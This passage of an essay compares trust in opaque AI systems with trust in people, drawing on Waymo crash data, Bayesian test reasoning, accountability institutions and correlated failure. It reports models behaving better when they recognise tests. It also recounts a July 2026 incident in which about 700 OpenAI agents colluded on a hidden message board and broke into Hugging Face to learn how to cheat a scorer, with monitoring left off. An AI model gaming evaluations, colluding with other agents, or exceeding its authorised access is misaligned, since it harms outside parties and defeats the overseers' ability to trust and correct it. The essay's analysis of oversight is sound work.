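In the most serious category, Waymo's cars had about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. These are Waymo's own figures, but anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety conducted the study, which covered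 a broader range of crashes than Waymo's own research. The study also found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars. This counts against the suspicion that robotaxis avoid some crashes only by braking in ways that cause others.

The record can't yet show whether robotaxis kill fewer people than human drivers do. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three people would die in 271 million miles of human driving, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of their standard. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles for a separate comparison of deaths. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes fatal crashes involving Waymo cars in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas, though Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

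The comparison group also includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo's cars could be much safer than the average driver but only slightly safer than a sober, attentive one. Nobody knows how many miles sober people drive in these cities, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. The five areas also get little snow. The figures don't adjust for the time of day when people and robotaxis drive.

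Even so, this is strong evidence that a Waymo car on these streets is less likely to hurt someone than the average driver, and researchers obtained it without explaining how the car's neural networks make decisions. Waymo estimates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. Keeping the cars off the road until someone fully understood the networks would mean accepting that people would go on being hurt in crashes like these.

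But the record didn't exist when Waymo first sent out driverless cars, so it can't have justified that decision. Waymo says it reviews every new version before release, using simulations, other tests and a written case for the car's safety. In one study, its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. Driving on real roads has since helped confirm that this kind of preparation was good enough.

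### Why a short driving test is enough for people

A learner can get a driving licence after less than an hour with an examiner. Defenders of the argument from human opacity might ask why a self-driving car should need hundreds of millions of miles of test driving, when the examiner understands the learner's brain no better than we understand the car's software.

Suppose the test consists of 30 manoeuvres and the learner makes no serious mistake. From this alone, the examiner could conclude only that she probably makes serious mistakes in fewer than about 10% of manoeuvres, and a 10% rate would be terrible for a driver. But he also knows how earlier drivers did. Bayesian statistics can combine such background knowledge with new evidence by treating the background knowledge as if it were a number of earlier trials.

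Suppose the examiner's knowledge of past drivers is equivalent to having seen this learner attempt 1,000 manoeuvres and fail 10. Before the test, he estimates the learner's failure rate at 10 in 1,000, or 1%. After 30 clean manoeuvres, his estimate is 10 in 1,030, or 0.97%. The test has hardly changed his estimate, which was already low.

Now suppose the examiner tests a wholly unfamiliar system and considers every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. Statisticians call this a *uniform prior*. It has the same effect as starting with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After 30 clean manoeuvres, he has one failure in 32, counting the imaginary results, so he estimates a failure rate of 3.1%, with a 95% upper bound of about 9%. The corresponding bound for the learner is about 1.5%. The unfamiliar system would need nearly 200 clean manoeuvres in a row to reach that.

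This calculation treats all learners as alike, which makes the test look less useful than it is. Suppose instead that 19 learners in 20 fail 0.5% of manoeuvres and the remaining one fails 10.5%, so the average is still 1%. A bad driver would complete 30 manoeuvres without a mistake less than 4% of the time, so almost everyone who passes is a good driver. The examiner's estimate of a passing learner's failure rate then falls to about 0.52%. The test is very useful in this case, but only because the examiner knows what kinds of learner there are.

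On either calculation, the short test is enough for a person because of what we already know about people, so requiring a longer test for a machine is not necessarily a double standard.

Defenders can reply that AI systems are no longer unfamiliar. Many people have used language models for years, and the record of earlier models could serve as background knowledge about a new one. This is reasonable if the new model is much like the old ones and does the same work. Waymo's figures similarly combine miles driven with many versions of its software.

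It is hard to decide how much an earlier record should count. Suppose the owner's previous bookkeeping program made 10 mistakes in 1,000 entries. If he thinks the new version is only loosely similar, he might count each old entry as a tenth of an entry, which gives him one mistake in 100. After 30 clean entries from the new version, his estimate of its error rate is 0.77%, with an upper bound of about 2.3%. That is much better than he could do from the 30 entries alone. But a tenth was a guess, and he can't check it by any calculation on the old entries.

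An old model's record can be almost useless for judging a new model if the two differ in a way that affects how they fail. Even a small change can matter. Extra training on a few thousand examples of insecure code changed GPT-4o's answers about subjects unrelated to programming. A more capable model may also fail in ways that were impossible for its predecessor. For example, a program without access to a company's bank account can't pay the wrong supplier. If the next version can make payments, the owner can't use the old record to judge how reliably it will make them. People's abilities change too, but more gradually than a model's can from one version to the next.

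### When the conditions change

A record of good results can mislead even if nobody changes the system, because it applies only to conditions like those in which the results occurred. Researchers call a difference between the conditions of testing and the conditions of use *distribution shift*. For example, robotaxis that have driven only where it rarely snows would face distribution shift in Minneapolis in January.

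London discusses a medical example in which the problem is harder to spot. Researchers trained computer models on hospital records to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, and found that patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk than others. The patients with asthma in the records did die less often, because doctors had usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they got better treatment. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide whom to send home, it would have denied patients with asthma the treatment that had lowered their risk.

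London replies that the model was accurate at what it was trained to predict, which was who dies under existing care, and that hospitals should use it only for that unless they test it separately for another use. This is a sound rule, and a trial of the new use would probably have exposed the danger, but a patient might have died in the trial. A record of accurate predictions could not have revealed the danger. The researchers found it without a trial because they could see what one of their simpler models had learned about asthma, and knew enough medicine to find it suspicious.

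Other people can also change the conditions on purpose. The owner's program may have read every honest supplier's invoice correctly for years. A fraudster who studies the program will look for a kind of invoice that it misreads and send only that kind. The failure rate on past invoices is very weak evidence of how often he will succeed.

A company can reduce the problem by restricting where people use its system, as Waymo does when it opens one city at a time. A narrow task helps too, because testers can cover most of what may happen. Neither works well for a general assistant, whose users bring it new tasks every day. People also do badly in unfamiliar conditions, and a driver from Phoenix may well slide off the road in her first snowstorm. But she has probably heard that snow is slippery, and she can slow down or stay home. Insurers know roughly how often drivers like her crash in snow.

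### Systems that recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to detect an official emissions test. The cars ran cleanly during the test, but on the road they gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. No number of clean results in the laboratory could have revealed this. Independent researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on the road.

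Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately. A language model may come to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, because tests often look unlike real work and the model can detect the difference. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported an attempt to train models not to secretly break rules or withhold information. In their tests, the rate of this behaviour fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for a smaller model, o4-mini. But after the training, the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. They misbehaved less when they wrote that they were being tested and more when they wrote that the situation was real. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising tests, and it is hard to say how much.

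Those models are now old, but the problem remains. Developers usually release a model with a system card, a report on its abilities and risks. In system cards from 2026, developers still describe models that can recognise tests, and caution that the models may have done well partly because they recognised them.

Suppose that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 99% of tests. Its failure rate in tests is then only a hundredth of its failure rate in real use. After 1,000 tests with no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3% in tests and therefore 30% in real use. More tests of the same kind would lower the bound for real use, but tests that are harder to recognise would lower it much faster.

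People also behave differently when they are watched. Drivers slow down for speed cameras, and a learner who knows she is being tested probably drives better than she will later with friends in the car. But we have decades of records of what new drivers do after they pass, so we know roughly how large the difference is, and insurers can charge them more. Nobody knows how large the difference is for a new AI model, and it may not be the same as it was for the previous one.

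Unlike driving examiners, developers can test a model on real past work, such as last year's invoices, which it may be unable to tell from new work. They can also look in its internal activity for signs that it recognises a test, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Past work is less useful for studying rare situations. Developers would find few real cases of a bank crediting a small firm with a million pounds by mistake, for example, and the model may be able to tell that an invented case is not real.

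### Questions that go beyond the record

People seldom rely on a record alone when they decide whom to trust. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *Why We Care About Understanding* that this is why we have the concept of understanding. A record takes a lot of work to collect and usually covers mostly routine conditions. People also can't tell from it whether an ability will last or collapse as soon as something changes. So they look for signs of understanding, by asking someone to explain a principle, to say what would happen if the facts were different, or to solve an unusually hard problem.

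In one of their examples, a novice driver knows that she should pull over when the temperature gauge reaches the red. A mechanic knows that the radiator cools the fluid that keeps the engine from overheating, and that a faulty thermostat can stop the fluid from circulating. On most days the two would drive equally well, and their records might be identical. But only the mechanic could work out what to do about a fault that neither had seen before, and a few questions would tell the two drivers apart.

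Queloz and Beckmann think that people should use such questions alongside records. They give a philosophical argument and report no experiments. Research on hiring gives their view some support. Sackett and colleagues found that tests of job knowledge predicted performance slightly better than samples of work did. But those samples were much shorter than an employee's full record, so the comparison is only suggestive.

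Language models have explained concepts correctly and then misapplied them, so a model's good answers could mislead the questioner. This is a problem for anyone who wants results to replace understanding.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a system knows little about its subject because it cannot explain it. Queloz and Beckmann believe that human understanding tends towards simple principles partly because people have to show others what they know and teach it. A system trained only to predict accurately is under no such pressure. It may end up with what they call *opaque understanding*, which gives good predictions but is too complicated for anyone to put into words. They think that many neural networks and large climate models are like this.

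If so, the quickest way to check whether a person's competence will last works badly on machines, so we have to rely more on their records, even though a record is the weaker guide to new situations. The owner can still learn more from his program's record by studying its mistakes. Queloz and Beckmann observe that someone who understands a subject tends to make errors that follow a pattern, whereas someone who doesn't fails erratically. If the bookkeeping program misdates only invoices that list two deliveries, he can check those himself. If its mistakes have nothing in common, he has to check everything or accept the risk.

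### Why compare AI with people at all?

Some critics ask why we should judge AI by the standards we apply to people rather than those we apply to other technologies. An engineer who could not explain why her bridge would stand up would not persuade anyone by pointing out that nobody understands the brain.

London accepts that explanations are essential in some fields. Structural engineers know the relevant causes so well that they can calculate in advance what a bridge will carry. Doctors mostly can't predict what a new drug will do, so they have to test it. Following Aristotle, he advises against demanding the same kind of explanation in every subject. On this view, neural networks are more like drugs than bridges, because nobody has a theory of them as reliable as the theory of bridges.

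But engineers most need to understand how a thing works when trial and error would be too dangerous. Aviation regulators want any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less often than about once in a billion flying hours. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Manufacturers therefore have to rely largely on knowing how each part can fail and on adding backups. If they had no such knowledge, it would be more sensible not to build the airliner than to accept a shorter test.

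AI systems vary too much for one of these comparisons to fit them all. A program that reads hospital scans is fairly similar to a drug, because doctors can try it on some patients, compare the results and stop if something goes wrong. A system that handles payments for thousands of firms is more like an airliner, especially since all its copies share the same flaws.

People are still the right comparison when the question is whether to replace them, as Coglianese and Lai argued about government, so it makes sense for Waymo to measure its cars against human drivers. That doesn't mean a machine should qualify on the same evidence as a person. We know a great deal about eighteen-year-olds before we test them. We also owe them some tolerance of risk while they gain experience, because without a licence they may be unable to reach a job. With robotaxis, our obligation is to the people who might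 be safer in them, not to the cars, and the best way to meet it is to start careful trials early.

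## Whether the institutions that govern people can govern AI systems

The owner of the small firm could risk hiring an accountant he didn't know because a professional body had examined her, a court could punish her for fraud, and her next employer would ask him for a reference. If the same institutions worked as well on AI systems, they could supply the missing premise in the argument from human opacity. But they depend on people fearing loss, acting at a speed others can follow, existing only once, and changing little from one year to the next. An AI system may not fit these assumptions, though the firm behind it sometimes does.

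### Licences, supervision and dismissal

A licence is useful only if whoever passed the test also does the work. An accountant is still the same person when she starts work, but a developer can substantially change a program with an update, and the owner may not notice. A program's licence would therefore have to apply to a specific version, and substantial retraining would require a new examination. Programs are easier to license than people in one respect, because one examination covers every identical copy.

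Lawmakers can also require the company behind an AI system to hold a licence. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving car will need an authorised company to answer for how it drives. The company still exists after the software changes, and it has something to lose if regulators withdraw its authorisation.

Supervision depends on someone being able to check a fair share of the work and step in before the damage is done. If the accountant enters 80 invoices a day, the owner can check ten of them. A program might enter and pay all 80 within seconds. The owner could make it wait for his approval, but he would lose much of the speed he bought it for, and he might soon start approving payments without reading them. Wood's handlers would face the same difficulty. A simple automatic limit, such as a block on any payment above £5,000 to a new supplier, can keep up with the program.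 It doesn't require anyone to understand the program, but it stops only the kinds of harm that somebody foresaw.

Dismissal removes a bad employee and makes the others more careful. A developer can remove a model more thoroughly than an employer can remove a person, since a dismissed embezzler may find another job. But nobody has shown that withdrawing one model makes later models behave better. News of the case might even do harm if it entered a later model's training text, because Tice and colleagues found that descriptions of badly behaved AI systems in that text can make an assistant behave worse.

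The developer may also hesitate, because it may well get most of its income from one model, whereas few companies depend that heavily on one employee.

### Liability and reputation

A court can't fine a program or send it to prison, so it has to hold a person or a company liable. That may be better for the victim. If an accountant steals two million pounds from a business and spends it, the owner will probably recover very little from her, whereas a large software company could repay a loss of that size caused by its program.

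But liability deters a company only up to the amount it can lose. Suppose a developer is worth £10 million, and each year its system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing £1 billion of harm. The expected harm is £1 million a year, but the shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is only £10,000 a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for £100,000 a year would prevent ten times its cost in expected harm, yet the shareholders would be better off without it. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, as it does for drivers, but insurers price drivers' risk from accident records and have no comparable records for a new model.

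Opacity also makes it harder for victims to prove that a product was defective and that the defect harmed them, which they usually must do to win a case. A revised European Union directive, which applies to products sold from December 2026, counts software as a product. It lets courts presume a defect if one is likely but the product is too complex for the victim to prove it. This shifts some of the burden of not knowing how the product works to its developer.

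Reputation restrains people only if they will still be around tomorrow and want work. The accountant spent years earning her good name and could lose it through one fraud. A running copy of a program may last only an afternoon, but its maker has a name to protect, which encourages it to fix faults that customers notice. Customers can't notice a fault before it causes trouble, though, so until then a company that skimps on testing may look as good as one that doesn't.

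### A thousand employees and a thousand copies

These institutions cope best when people fail one at a time. Suppose a company hires 1,000 bookkeepers, and each has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, such as being willing to pay any invoice marked "urgent". If the flaws are independent, the company can expect 10 flawed bookkeepers. The chance of more than 20 is below 1 in 500, and the chance that all 1,000 are flawed is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero.

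Now suppose the company runs 1,000 copies of one model that has a 1% chance of the same flaw. The average number of flawed copies is again ten, because there is a 99% chance that no copy has the flaw and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The risk that many copies will fail in the same way because they share a flaw is called *correlated failure*.

If each flawed bookkeeper costs the company £10,000, the average loss is £100,000 in both cases. With people, the company will lose about that much and can set the money aside. With copies, it will probably lose nothing, but it has a 1% chance of losing £10 million, which could bankrupt it.

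Correlated failure also undermines checks that rely on a second opinion. Many firms require two people to approve a large payment. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of having the flaw, independently of the other, the chance that both have it is 1 in 10,000. If two copies of one model approve the payment, the chance is still 1 in 100, because the copies share any flaw, so the second approval adds no protection against it. A second model from another developer would help, but the two models will have learned from much of the same text and may share some flaws. If the correlation between their flaws is 0.5, the chance that both are flawed is 0.01² + 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 1 in 200. That is about half the risk of using one model, but about 50 times the risk of using two independent people.

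But one correction can repair every copy of an AI system. A company with ten flawed bookkeepers has to find and retrain each one, and will later hire more people with the same flaw. When one AI copy fails, the developer has a warning about all 1,000 and can fix them together. Over many years, this could outweigh the danger of shared flaws if the first failures are small and somebody notices them.

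Central control can also spread a fault faster than anyone can correct it. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start properly, and staff had to repair them by hand. Developers can limit the harm from a bad update by releasing each new version to a few customers first, although this also makes central corrections somewhat slower.

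### What a contract leaves out

The accountant's contract may require her to keep the books and pay suppliers on time. It probably doesn't forbid using a supplier's password to check an invoice, or paying suppliers with the money for next week's wages. Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it doesn't specify what should happen in every case, and nearly all contracts are incomplete.

In 2018 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued that the goals developers give AI systems are incomplete in the same way as contracts between people. Those contracts work despite their gaps because institutions such as culture and law supply the missing terms. The accountant knows without reading her contract that the password is off limits, partly because of shared human nature and partly because she has lived among people who would be shocked if she used it. If she used it anyway, a court could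 read the missing term into the contract. An AI system that treated its stated goal as the whole agreement would have nothing to fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore proposed research on building AI that can connect an incomplete contract to the norms around it, as people do.

Language models have learned from human writing what people expect, and can usually state that a bookkeeper shouldn't use somebody else's password. This makes part of the problem look easier, but a person can know about an unwritten term and still break it, which is why people rely on courts as well as culture to enforce contracts. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models likewise broke limits they had recognised.

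### Seven hundred agents in one attack

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran tens of thousands of *agents*, copies of a model that each work through a task in many steps, and meant to keep them apart. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later sent investigators to OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it.

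One internal research model did most of this. Greenblatt (2026) estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, his own summary of the inquiry, that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. So the incident is largely a case of copies of the same model acting together.

Of the 533 agents already active on the board at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, although METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. A conspiracy of that size among people would be very hard to keep secret. If each of 533 employees independently had only a 1% chance of alerting a manager, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99⁵³³, or more than 99%. OpenAI discovered what had happened through a security alert, eight days after the attack began.

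However, the figure doesn't show how alike the copies would have been if they had stayed apart. They were in similar situations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents also influenced each other. One held back from running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system until another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The 700 were also a small share of the tens of thousands of agents, though most of the others apparently never found the board, so nobody knows what they would have done.

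The copies also did not all behave alike. OpenAI describes agents that refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. Some took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. Copies with the same weights can act differently because they have read different messages, or by chance. The worked example, in which either every copy fails or none does, is therefore too simple for agents like these.

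Other details bear on the assumptions behind deterrence and reputation. Some agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets ran experiments that could ruin their own results but might help the other agents. A threat to an individual agent would have had little effect on them. Yet METR also describes an agent that dropped an experiment because it might have failed its own task, so its score did affect its behaviour. Agents also adopted names, and one accidentally posted under another's. Eventually at least 19 of them published cryptographic keys and used them to sign 429 messages, to prove who had sent them. A reputation requires a link like this between a name and whoever uses it, which people get mostly from having one face and one body.

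The incident also tested supervision. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal and then went ahead. OpenAI concluded that safeguards have to work as fast as the agents do. But much of the delay had ordinary human causes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs. A team at OpenAI had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant those signs were.

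OpenAI also hadn't applied its usual monitoring of models' reasoning to these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In a later evaluation, running the model with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce its tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. These are OpenAI's own findings, and METR's inquiry didn't cover safeguards. If they are right, the incident is stronger evidence that OpenAI had left much of its supervision switched off than that supervision can't work on such agents.

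### How people have done the same

People under the same pressure can cheat in similar ways too. In 2016 American regulators fined the bank Wells Fargo after staff had opened perhaps two million accounts that customers hadn't authorised. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees for this over five years. Its managers had set sales targets that many of the staff felt they could not meet honestly, much as OpenAI had given some agents tasks that they could not solve. The employees had separate brains and upbringings, but their flaws weren't independent either, because the same pressure led thousands of them to cheat.

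The people also did more harm than the agents. Customers paid fees on accounts they had never asked for, while OpenAI's agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and, according to the company, did not affect OpenAI's own customers. A fair comparison is between the agents and real workforces, whose members sometimes conspire.

Still, the institutions had more time and more means of deterrence at the bank than with the agents. The scheme grew over years, and some employees told the Los Angeles Times about the pressure in 2013, nearly three years before the fine. The agents went from a first message to a large attack within about three days. The bank's staff also had reasons to fear exposure, such as mortgages to pay and careers to lose, and after the scandal other bankers could learn from their example.

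OpenAI quarantined the main model's weights, which, like a dismissal, removed the model from use, in this case every copy of it. But the company traced part of the problem to training, where attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common and earned rewards. Another model trained in the same way might behave similarly, so the training had to change. OpenAI says it now rewards models for stopping safely when a task is impossible, and is building exercises that teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions. Training can change a model's conduct more directly than fear of dismissal changes a clerk's, but it corrects only what the people who set the rewards can detect, as Chen and colleagues' experiments with planted hints showed.

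### Reasons owed to the people affected

When a bank refuses a woman a loan, she can't dismiss its staff or inspect its software. She can ask for the reason, and without one she will find it hard to complain to anyone else. Several writers hold that the bank owes her a reason whether its staff or its software made the decision. If they are right, asking for a reason when software decides is not a double standard.

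Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, bases this duty on people's ability to plan their lives. He imagines GOV-1, a program that chooses candidates for every government job from a questionnaire. It chooses better than any committee, applicants can appeal, and the government takes responsibility for mistakes. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers, so a student who wants a government job can't tell whether to take an extra mathematics course or stay in the student union. She would be in the same position if a committee kept its criteria secret.

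Vaassen calls a system opaque to someone to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp what causes its results. Roughly, a factor is a cause if changing it alone would change the result. If better references would have got an applicant the job, her weak references are part of the explanation for her rejection, and she can do something about them. She needs to know the patterns that hold widely, but she can ignore quirks such as a username format that raises a few applicants' chances by 0.02%.

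This is a good account of why applicants need explanations, but it applies only to decisions that people can prepare for. A patient, for example, can't improve her scan results by planning for the scan. Publishing what GOV-1 rewards might also teach applicants to give the right answers without becoming better candidates, which would make its choices worse. Exams have the same problem, but most schools still tell students what the exam will cover.

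In 2023 the philosophers David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl offered a different basis, arguing that people who make decisions about others owe them due consideration and can breach this duty by using an opaque system. A judge who decided a burglar's sentence by tossing a coin would wrong him even if the sentence turned out to be fair. On this view, the opacity of brains does not answer the objection to opaque systems, because the judge can take the burglar's guilty plea into account without knowing how her neurons work. If she adopts a program's score instead, she may not know whether his plea affected it.

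A defender of opaque systems might reply that the burglar mainly wants the right sentence, and that someone could write a sound justification for it afterwards. Such a justification may satisfy a patient who wants to know whether a treatment suits her, but it won't satisfy a loan applicant who suspects prejudice, because a good reason to refuse her may not be the bank's actual reason. And if Peters is right that people tend to keep to the reasons they give, an official's stated reason also gives the next applicant some protection.

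The law already requires partial explanations. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, notes that the EU's data protection rules reflect what we ask of people, which is to justify their decisions to some extent. The aim, for now, is to let people who use a program explain the decisions they based on it, and he doesn't expect the program to explain its own reasoning. He also distinguishes systems that even experts can't explain from those that a company could explain but doesn't. The opacity of brains doesn't excuse a company's failure to explain the second kind.

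Vaassen complained in 2022 that the EU's rules gave people only a vague right to learn about the "logic" of an automated decision. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice interpreted that right more generously. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated assessment, had rated the customer a poor credit risk. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

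This standard is close to the one Zerilli and colleagues defend. A developer can often meet it by altering records and testing how the system's output changes. The word "actually" makes the standard harder to meet, because an explanation drawn from a simpler stand-in model may not match how the original system works.

The customer also needs a way to challenge the result. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 submissions about proposed ethical principles for AI in Australia. The submitters thought challenges to algorithmic decisions required the same processes as challenges to human ones. Most were companies and academics, so their views may not reflect the public's. EU law gives people a right to contest some fully automated decisions and to have a person step in, but it doesn't specify how that person should review the case. In an earlier survey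 that Lyons and colleagues cite, 230 of 519 social media users had appealed against a platform's decision, and many of them had trouble doing so. Some platforms offered no review at all, though they could have provided one without understanding any neural network.

### Outside evaluators, audits and fines

An AI system can't be ashamed or go to prison, so most of the substitutes being developed for these sanctions apply to the company instead. Some let outsiders investigate inside the company. METR's investigators, for example, spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, and no auditor gets comparable records from a human suspect.

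In other ways, METR's investigators were worse placed than the auditor who checks the small firm's books. The questions OpenAI and METR agreed on in advance did not cover how well the safeguards had worked, how far the security damage went or whether the planned remedies would help. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that, apart from the cases it notes, nothing removed mattered to the conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It admits that while drafting the report it considered that companies might stop inviting outsiders in. There were too many records for people to read, so METR had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of them. It also couldn't question the main model.

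METR praised OpenAI's openness, and its report contains plenty that embarrasses the company, but OpenAI had invited the investigators in. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations to go further and examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour, which could take weeks or months. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would match the promise, though either company could later withdraw.

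Audits required by law are harder to refuse, and Illinois's SB 315 is an attempt to provide for audits of AI developers. Financial auditors have detailed rules about what correct accounts look like, but nobody has comparable rules for a safe neural network. An auditor who doesn't understand the network's weights can still check whether a company follows its own procedures. She could have discovered that OpenAI's monitoring wasn't running on its most dangerous tests, or that a warning from May had not reached the people who needed it.

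The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on companies that supply general-purpose models. It can demand documents, have independent experts evaluate a model, and restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawal matters more than fines because it lets someone other than the developer remove a model from that market. Nobody yet knows how readily the Commission will use these powers, or whether it can judge a model quickly enough to prevent harm.

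The United States has taken a softer approach at the national level. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House that the Associated Press described as an agreement to police themselves. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that broke it would mainly risk its reputation.

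All these measures work best while a firm controls every copy of its model. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run a copy. OpenAI expects such models to soon match the abilities of the models in the July incident. A regulator could fine the developer of a published model and forbid others to use it, but neither the regulator nor the developer could recall the copies or correct them all at once.
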